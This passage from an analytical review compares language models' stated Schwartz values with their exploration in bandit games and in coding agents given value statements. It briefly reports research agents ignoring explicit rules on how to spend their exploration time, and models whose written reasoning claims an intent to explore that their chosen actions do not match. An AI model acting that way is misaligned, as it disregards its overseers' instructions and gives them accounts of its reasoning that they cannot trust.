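A better test would change the training and leave the instructions alone. Researchers could train two copies of a language model on the same tasks, one for success on the first attempt and the other for success over many attempts, without mentioning values, and then give both Schwartz's questionnaire and a bandit game. If the claim is right, the copy trained for many attempts will explore more and also rate stimulation and self-direction higher. A third copy, trained for one attempt but with a larger α,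 would help rule out the possibility that more varied answers alone had changed the ratings.

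## Language models: the values they state and the way they explore

If openness to change amounts to favouring exploration, a language model whose answers rate stimulation and self-direction highly should also explore more. Researchers have often measured language models' stated values and their exploration, but mostly in separate studies. The stated values are also hard to measure, because a model's answers depend a good deal on how the researcher asks.

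### Does Schwartz's circle appear in the answers?

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave a 57-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire to six models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. With a plain prompt, the model only rated how similar it was to each person described. With other prompts, it answered as someone with a given name, or as someone with what the researchers call a value anchor, a single stated priority such as "obeying all rules and laws".

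They calculated how the values correlated across many sets of answers and drew the results as maps, with strongly correlated values close together. They then compared each map with one based on data from 53,472 people. The table gives the mismatch, where zero is a perfect match, at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Plain prompt | With a name | With a value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
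| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

With the plain prompt, the models tended either to give almost the same answers every time or to answer questions about the same value inconsistently. Rozen and colleagues conclude that we can't treat the models as individuals with coherent priorities. With an anchor, the answers came much closer to the circle of values found in humans. Most models rated the anchored value highest, its neighbours nearly as high, and the values opposite it lowest.

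This is good evidence that the models have learned how people's values go together, but much weaker evidence that they have values of their own. The differences between one set of answers and the next came from the instructions, so a model could produce the same circle by playing the roles it was given, without holding any of those values itself.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked inside language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, for the difference between values expressed with and without instruction. They collected the models' responses to real users' queries, once with no instruction about values and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. Another model sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then subtracted the models' average internal activity for responses that didn't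 express the value from the average for those that did. The result is a list of numbers called a direction. Adding this direction to a model's activity as it answers Schwartz's questionnaire can raise its score on that value.

The directions from instructed and uninstructed responses partly overlapped, but each also had a distinct part. The part specific to uninstructed responses made the model's wording more varied, while the part specific to instructed responses made it follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation. A model told to value stimulation may therefore change partly because it is following instructions more closely, so a test of the claim should use values that a model expresses without being told to.

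### No settled place for openness

Studies disagree about which values models favour. A review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), reports that models tend to favour self-transcendence and conservation, and lean strongly towards conformity and security. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite. They gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries based on the World Values Survey and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

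Zhang and colleagues' main table lists 12 models that they class as closed. Stimulation ranks first in nine of these, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in only two of the ten open models, which are mostly small. Most of the leading models resembled the rarest of five groups of people in the survey. This group makes up about 10% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues think training text and human feedback probably amplify values that people describe in positive terms.

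I am cautious about these rankings. The paper describes its largest group of people as high in stimulation and self-direction, but the table lists that group's top three values as power, universalism and conformity, so the ranking may measure something other than importance in the ordinary sense. Stimulation was also among the values that changed most when the prompt described a stressful situation.

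The opposition between openness and conservation seems to appear when researchers compare language models with one another. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived a set of values from language models, including risk-taking, and correlated them with Schwartz's values.

| Schwartz's value | Correlation with risk-taking across models |
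|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.60 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 |
| Hedonism | 0.49 |
| Tradition | −0.57 |
| Conformity | −0.72 |
| Security | −0.78 |

These correlations are stronger than most correlations between values and traits in people. But they link openness to risk, which is not the same as exploration in either models or people.

A model's answers to questions can also differ from what it does as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,335 tasks in which two values conflict, though the task description doesn't say so. Another model scores how far the agent's actions served each value. On Schwartz's values, 14 agents averaged 6.93 for security and 6.80 for self-direction, the two highest scores, and 5.00 for stimulation, the second lowest. The high averages for both security and self-direction make it hard to describe these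 agents as either open or conservative, but they don't contradict the circle, which concerns how scores vary from one agent to another.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models whose answers put stimulation first, was also one of the 14 agents. Its scores as an agent depended on its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When Dong and colleagues moved it from a basic harness to one called OpenClaw, its conformity score rose by 2.62, and conformity moved from seventh to second among the ten values. The same change lowered stimulation in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 but raised it in Kimi K2.5, from 4.62 to 5.93. Researchers comparing a model's values with its exploration would therefore have to measure both in the same harness.

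### Early failures to explore

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave bandit problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The prompt described five buttons and listed the results so far, and the model chose the next button. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so it could learn only from the prompt.

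The researchers counted the runs in which a player never chose the best button in the second half of the game. Such a player can't discover its mistake however long it continues. The table gives the results for games of 100 rounds. Each GPT-4 figure comes from only ten runs.

| Player | Runs without the best button in the second half |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% |
| Upper confidence bound | 2% |
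| Greedy rule | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0% |

The best prompt included a hint to balance exploring and exploiting, each button's average reward and number of tries, and a reminder to reason before answering. No other combination of model and prompt explored satisfactorily. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button and used those probabilities to pick one at random, it avoided the failure in the table but kept choosing bad buttons nearly as often as good ones. A temperature of 1 didn't help much either, so more random choices did not make up for a lack of directed exploration.

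In longer games of 200 rounds, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half in 3% of 40 runs with the summary of past results and 12% without it. Its failure to explore therefore seems to have been partly a failure to keep track of the results.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked more closely at why models fail, using three sizes of Gemma 2. When the models wrote out their reasoning, with ten buttons and 50 turns, the smallest tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its record, even if its reward was low. The largest mostly avoided this but still settled too early on the best button it had tried.

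The researchers then asked the largest model to calculate upper confidence bounds and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But it could work out that an untried button was worth trying and still press a familiar one. When it had identified the right button, it pressed it only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best one it had already tried (64% according to the paper's introduction).

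Reinforcement learning on bandit problems reduced this greediness. After 30,000 updates, the smallest model covered 12% more of the buttons. Adding one unit of reward for each untried button it pressed, a simple version of the curious agents' bonus, raised its coverage from 50% to 70%. Reward training can therefore broaden a model's choices, although it can also cause entropy collapse. Here, as in meta-reinforcement learning, the model could get credit for an early try that led to more reward later.

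Schmied and colleagues also had the models try every button once before choosing freely. The largest model then did almost as well as the upper confidence bound rule. It could use information about the buttons fairly well, but it didn't seek out enough on its own.

### People and newer models

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a comparison with human players. The study used a game with four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, while some buttons are temporarily blocked, and then names the biased one.

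The 46 people who completed the study answered correctly about 61% of the time, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. A perfect player would be right 67.8% of the time, and a guesser 25%. The researchers split each player's shortfall into the loss from choosing uninformative buttons and the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion. Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model lost more than people did by choosing uninformative buttons. Longer reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from uninformative buttons by only 3.0.

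This game resembles best-arm identification, the free testing period described earlier. Nothing the player sees before the final answer earns a reward, so there is no exploration–exploitation trade-off. The game also gives another reason not to measure exploration by variety, since a player who kept switching buttons for variety's sake would learn less. If the first press of a button shows red, the probability that it is the biased one rises from 25% to 37.5%, and the best next move is to press it again.

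Without long reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. In games of 15 rounds, the button it pressed had only about a 25% chance of being the biased one, given the evidence so far. With long reasoning, this figure rose to 61%.

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that some newer models can handle a simple bandit problem well. They tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In some tests the options' names were meaningless strings. In others they were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", either matched to the rewards or with "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped. The table gives regret as a share of the worst possible regret for tests in which each option's reward stayed the same from one try to the next.

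| Player | Meaningless names | Correct rank names | Swapped rank names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With meaningless names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini did about as well as the standard rule, so not every current model shows the older failures. But this problem was much easier than the one GPT-4 was given in 2024, because a single try of each option revealed everything and the prompt supplied each option's average reward. A fair comparison would give the newer models the five noisy buttons and the basic prompt.

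When the options' names were swapped, Qwen3-32B and OLMo mostly kept choosing the one called "Highest", although it gave the smallest reward. Trusting a name is usually sensible, since the best option in ordinary text tends to have the most favourable description. These models relied on what they had learned from human writing even though they could have discovered their mistake in a couple of tries.

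The models also explored much more when all the rewards were negative (−25, −50 and −75), although the differences between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues treat this as a bias. The extra exploration may be reasonable, because a player who doesn't know the range of possible rewards has some reason to think they can improve on a loss.

### Comparing the two in the same models

None of these studies measured both Schwartz's values and exploration in the same model. A few models appear in separate studies of values and of exploration, though the versions may differ.

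| Model | Answers about values | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Stimulation first, self-direction second (Zhang and colleagues) | Failed with every prompt (Krishnamurthy and colleagues) |
| GPT-4 | Poor match to the circle with the plain prompt (Rozen and colleagues) | Succeeded with one prompt (Krishnamurthy and colleagues) |
| GPT-5 | Stimulation first, hedonism second (Zhang and colleagues) | Chose what to sample less well than people (Guiomar and colleagues) |
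| Gemma 2 27B | Poor match to the circle with the plain prompt (Rozen and colleagues) | Tried 65% of ten buttons in 50 turns (Schmied and colleagues) |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 both ranked stimulation first, and neither was good at looking for information. This is mild evidence against the prediction, but two models are far too few to establish a correlation, and the game GPT-5 played didn't involve a trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

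The effects of written reasoning are somewhat more informative. Reasoning raised Gemma 2's coverage of the buttons from 25% to between 40% and 65%. In the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, reasoning changed the stated values only slightly. The largest average change was a rise of 0.056 in hedonism. They describe the overall shift as towards conservation and self-enhancement, with openness largely unaffected. If stated openness and exploration had a common source, I would expect reasoning that increases exploration this much to increase stated openness too. The comparison is indirect because the two results come from different models.

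A simpler explanation is that stated values come from human text and later tuning, while exploration depends on how well a model uses information. There is good evidence for the claim about values. Models can reproduce the human circle of values from a one-line instruction, and Zhang and colleagues found that tuning models to follow instructions shifted their values in different directions in different model families. The claim about exploration is supported by the finding that a summary of past results improved GPT-4's exploration without adding new information or changing its assigned goal.

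But skill can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 2 27B often worked out the right button and then pressed a familiar one, which looks more like a habit than a failure to calculate. A defender of the claim could call that habit a rudimentary form of conservation, but would have to show that models with more of the habit also give more conservative answers about values. The swapped names also count against the simple explanation, since they show that associations learned from text affect how models explore, not only what they say about values.

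The obvious next step is to give a bandit game to the 106 models whose stated values researchers have already measured. That number gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.27, if each model counts as a separate case. (Models from the same family resemble one another, so the real chance is lower.)

A positive correlation could still be misleading because model size could produce it, just as age could in a mixed-age group of people. Larger models tend to explore better, and their answers may also give stimulation more weight. Comparing differently trained copies of one model, as suggested earlier, would avoid this problem, and researchers could start with Jiang and colleagues' versions of Qwen3-4B.

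Researchers could also change a model's values without changing its training. With Han and colleagues' method, they could add the direction for stimulation to the model's internal activity while it plays a bandit game, without mentioning values in the prompt. If the claim is right, the model should choose less-tested options more often, and the effect should be larger when it has more choices left. If the direction only makes the model's output more varied, its choices should become less consistent even when it knows the options equally well.

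## Coding agents told to value openness or conservation

Giving language models different values and watching how they search would test the claim more directly than comparing separate studies of values and exploration. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), of Cognizant AI Lab, came close to this in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. They wrote short statements of values for coding agents and compared the programs the agents produced.

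In the main experiments, the agents ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 inside Claude Code, software that lets the model edit files and run programs. Each agent had to improve a program for one task, such as playing a game, over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. The agent remembered nothing between sessions except what it had saved, which included code and notes on what had failed.

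At the start of every session, the agent read an instruction file with safety rules, a pointer to the task and a statement of values. It then had to choose the one change that would most advance those values. Liang and colleagues wrote a statement of about 135 words for each of Schwartz's four broad groups of values. They told the openness agents to maintain several approaches, to prefer a "bold transformation" such as a different algorithm over a "safe incremental tweak", and to treat convergence as failure. They told the conservation agents to take the smallest well-tested step, reuse what had worked and regard a solved problem as done.

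There were also two controls. One was a single sentence telling the agent it had no inherent values. The other, a placebo, was a passage of similar length about pleasures such as birdsong and the smell of rain. Liang and colleagues ran each of the six versions ten times on each of six tasks and scored the finished programs on test data the agents had never seen.

### The scores

The study reports differences as Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a run from one group outscores a run from another, minus the chance of the reverse. Comparing ten runs with ten others gives 100 pairs. If the openness runs score higher in 80 of these pairs and lower in 20, delta is 0.80 − 0.20 = +0.60. A delta of +1 means every run in the first group outscored every run in the second.

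| Task | What the program does | Openness against no values | Conservation against no values | Openness against conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Draws a polygon around mackerel that leaves out sardines | +0.60 | −0.64 | +1.00 |
| Circle Packing | Fits circles into a square | +0.60 | −0.24 | +0.72 |
| Entity Matching | Judges whether two records describe the same product | +0.28 | −0.58 | +0.60 |
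| SZ-Tetris | Plays a hard version of Tetris | +0.38 | −0.14 | +0.54 |
| Symbolic Regression | Finds formulas that fit data | +0.50 | +0.34 | +0.30 |
| Game 2048 | Plays a sliding-tile game | −0.10 | −0.46 | −0.02 |
| All tasks | | +0.38 | −0.27 | +0.58 |

All three pooled differences are statistically significant. The last one means an openness run beat a conservation run about 79% of the time. The pooled difference between the placebo and no values was only −0.06, so the length of the text doesn't explain the results.

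Delta measures how consistently one group outscores the other, not the size of the gap. On ALE-Bench, every openness run beat every conservation run, but the average openness score was 12% higher (571,927 compared with 511,544). Agents given no values averaged 550,220, so the conservation statement lowered the score more than the openness statement raised it.

The results for single tasks are less reliable. Agents told to value openness differed significantly from agents given no values on only two tasks, and agents told to value conservation did so on only one. Liang and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of comparisons. On Game 2048, even the placebo agents did significantly worse than the agents given no values. A passage about birdsong seems unlikely to hurt an agent's play, and with six such comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a quarter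 of the time.

### What the agents built

The statements' effect on the agents' work was clearest in ALE-Bench. One way to draw the polygon is to divide the sea into columns and adjust where the shape starts and ends in each. All ten conservation agents kept to this approach. The ten openness agents all ended up with a freer one. They either added and removed cells anywhere in a connected region (free-cell search) or used a graph cut to calculate which cells to include. Agents given the other statements were split between the two approaches. Where agents given the same statement used both, the freer approach scored higher on average.

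The openness agents probably won on this task largely because a better algorithm existed and they were more likely to reach it. In the lunch example, this is like the place next door turning out to be a 9. How much openness helps therefore depends on what there is to find, and the claim doesn't require openness to help on every task.

In Circle Packing, most agents used the same method to adjust a given arrangement of circles, but they differed in how they came up with arrangements. Most openness agents kept a population of candidates or combined parts of different ones, and no conservation agent's final program did either.

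The openness agents also wrote longer programs. On ALE-Bench their programs averaged 1,771 lines, compared with 949 for agents with no values and 395 for conservation agents. They wrote longer programs than agents with no values on all six tasks. Longer programs tended to score somewhat better, with an average correlation of 0.29, but the correlation was about zero on Game 2048. Two language-model reviewers examined programs from two tasks, ALE-Bench and Circle Packing, and on average rated the openness programs less maintainable, though the ratings overlapped.

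On the same two tasks, language-model reviewers read the code, its history and the agents' notes, and classified each session's work on the algorithm as exploration, exploitation or both. The openness agents spent a larger share of their sessions exploring and adopted more methods, mostly early in the run. A good bandit learner also explores early, but any agent has more untried methods at the start of a run, so the timing is weak evidence that these agents behave like one.

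The reviewers' classification may be biased. Agents had to note how, if at all, their values affected each choice, so the reviewers could probably tell which statement an agent had read. The difference in algorithms on ALE-Bench is better evidence, because it depends less on what a reviewer counts as exploring.

Conservation agents changed less than openness agents on ALE-Bench, but they didn't simply gather less information. They ran the practice scorer about 50 times per run, compared with 33 times for openness agents.

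### Changing the wording, the task and the model

Liang and colleagues repeated the ALE-Bench comparison with the statements rewritten in three ethical styles, with agents that could edit their own values, and with weaker models. The table gives average scores.

| Version | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements, Opus 5 | 571,927 | 511,544 |
| Rewritten as rules | 559,659 | 478,644 |
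| Rewritten as outcomes to weigh | 561,063 | 524,396 |
| Rewritten as traits of character | 566,676 | 519,751 |
| Agents could edit their values | 557,242 | 536,851 |
| Original statements, Claude Sonnet | 478,869 | 393,062 |

Even the lowest-scoring openness version on Opus 5 beat the highest-scoring conservation version, so the advantage doesn't depend on one exact wording. The wording still matters, because openness scored significantly lower when written as rules or outcomes. (The rewrites were also longer than the originals, so their length could be responsible.)

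The advantage disappeared on Claude Haiku, the weakest model. Openness agents averaged 292,861, close to the conservation agents' average, and neither group improved much from session to session. An agent that can't write a better algorithm gains little from being told to replace the one it has. But the advantage didn't grow steadily with ability, since the gap was larger on Sonnet than on Opus 5.

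In a separate version of Game 2048, agents could only tune the settings of an existing search engine. The range of average scores across the six statements was 0.70 standard deviations, down from 1.81 when agents could rewrite everything. Liang and colleagues suggest that values matter more when agents are free to replace the algorithm. This is plausible, but openness and conservation hardly differed even in the original version. Much of the original spread came from the self-transcendence agents, which averaged 78,627 points, compared with 126,177 for agents given no values. Their statement included an instruction to take no more than their share of a shared machine, which may have lowered their scores because more computing time allows a deeper search.

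### Exploration by instruction

The openness statement includes an instruction to prefer a different algorithm, and an agent that obeys it will try different algorithms. Much of the exploration that the study found is therefore already written into the statement. The way Claude Code presents instructions may strengthen the effect. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code introduces its standard instruction file with a note that the contents override any default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly.

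The statements also differ from Schwartz's values. The openness statement leaves out excitement and living as one chooses. The conservation statement leaves out obedience and custom, and adds the idea that a solved problem is done. That idea isn't part of security, conformity or tradition. It isn't exploitation either, since an exploiter would keep making small improvements as long as they were worthwhile. Some of conservation's poor results may come from agents that thought they had finished.

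A better test would use statements closer to Schwartz's portraits, with no advice about programming. The agent would then have to work out for itself that openness is connected to exploring. Two studies that used broader descriptions of values suggest that it might not.

In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-4o played an IT professional deciding how to spend an evening after work. With self-direction set to 0.9 and hedonism to 0.5 or less, it chose the gym in nearly all of its 100 trials. With hedonism at 0.6, it still chose the gym 93% of the time. A strong openness value made the model's choices predictable because the model treated one activity as the self-directed choice.

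Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, gave values to agents that shopped and made bookings on imitation websites. An agent acting for someone who valued tradition, a conservation value, explored by searching for cafés and reading their descriptions to find one that was family-owned or long established. Agents given a value generally looked at more of a site than agents given a concrete preference, such as vegan food. Discount and best-seller badges reduced this exploration. GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.86 on tasks without them.

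Varying the number of sessions could also help show whether an agent is simply obeying the openness statement or weighing what information is worth. Liang and colleagues gave every agent 15 sessions. If some agents had only one or two, those that explore to learn for later should become less bold, while those that merely follow the statement should stay as bold as before, since it makes no exception for short runs.

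The experiment can't show that training produces openness or conservation, because the researchers wrote the values and the model's parameters never changed. The agents that could edit their own value statements came closest to acquiring values from experience. If experience of a task where exploring pays off made agents more open, the openness agents should have stayed bold and the conservation agents should have become bolder. The conservation agents improved significantly, but the openness agents got significantly worse and no longer clearly beat the agents with no values. On a preliminary reading, the edited statements became longer and mostly specific to the task. These agents seem to have used their values as working notes, whereas Schwartz describes values as goals that apply across situations.

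### Instructions that don't lead to useful exploration

The openness statement may not have the same effect in other kinds of work. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ignored explicit rules about how much time to spend on exploration and dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day. Unlike these agents, the coding agents had a simple score for judging whether a new direction was working, which may have made it easier for them to stay bold.

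Models can also write that they intend to explore without doing so. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared the intention to explore in a model's written reasoning with the experiments it chose. The stated intention had almost no correlation with how new or rare the chosen experiments were. The correlation became positive once the model had a tool that estimated how uncertain each option was. A sincere-sounding statement of openness is therefore poor evidence of exploration, and in the coding study the code is better evidence than such statements.

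Exploring more doesn't always help, either. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models improve solutions to eight problems over 30 rounds. The novelty of a model's suggestions didn't predict its final result. The best models made frequent small improvements in an increasingly narrow area, which sounds more like the conservation statement. Novelty helped only when the search stayed close to solutions that already worked.

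The two findings may be compatible. Zhang and colleagues compared different models, mostly older ones, which suggested one solution at a time, whereas a coding agent could spend half an hour building and testing a new approach before deciding whether to keep it. The agents told to value openness adopted most of their methods early, so they may have spent the later sessions refining them. No other group seems to have repeated the coding experiment, so it is unclear how much its results depend on these conditions.

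### When failures cost little

The coding agents lost almost nothing when a rewrite failed. Suppose a rewrite has a one in five chance of adding 10 points, and a small adjustment reliably adds 1. If the agent can discard a failed rewrite, trying one adds 2 points on average, more than the adjustment. If each failure did 2 points of permanent damage, the rewrite would add only 0.4 on average, and the adjustment would be better.

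In the experiment, an agent could return to its last saved version and lose only that session's work. The main result counted only the final program, which makes the task similar to best-arm identification, where scores during testing don't count. Liang and colleagues also calculated each run's average score over all 15 sessions. If exploring had lowered scores along the way, openness should have had a smaller advantage on this measure, but the advantage was about the same (+0.40 against no values, compared with +0.38 for the final program).

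So there was nothing that valuing security could help protect. The conservation agents did keep their code easy for someone else to maintain, but that didn't count towards the score. A company that had to maintain these programs for ten years might prefer the shorter ones.

An experiment on risk shows how much the penalty for failure can matter. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B choose among nine places to look for food. The places further out held more food but carried a higher risk of capture by a predator. A captured agent took a fixed loss and kept playing. The researchers told some agents that they disliked risk, some that they were neutral about it and some that they sought it.

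The table shows their results after 60 practice trials. The last column is a rough estimate of what they would have earned if the first capture had ended the game. It is the average reward divided by the capture rate, assuming the agents made the same choices.

| Attitude to risk | Average place (1 to 9) | Captured | Reward per trial | Total if capture ended the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 3.1 | 15% | 7.7 | 53 |
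| Neutral | 4.5 | 27% | 12.1 | 45 |
| Seeking | 7.2 | 58% | 14.7 | 25 |

The cautious agents earned the least in the actual game but would have earned the most if capture had been final. A similar change could reverse the ranking of openness and conservation in the coding study.

After 60 trials in the risk experiment, the agents had had a good chance to learn how dangerous each place was, so the differences between them probably reflect tolerance for risk more than interest in information. The openness results may have the same explanation, and telling a coding agent to be bold may likewise make it readier to gamble. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites research in which openness to experience was associated with more risk-taking when people stood to gain, but less when they stood to lose.

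Researchers could repeat the coding experiment but end each run the first time an agent saves a program that scores worse than the previous one. Agents could still test new ideas before saving them. If conservation is a form of exploitation, the conservation agents should still test few new approaches. If it is closer to a limit on harm, they should be careful about what they save but test new approaches as freely as the openness agents do. Researchers couldn't use the current conservation statement to distinguish these explanations, because it includes a preference for proven approaches. They would need one that covers only safety.
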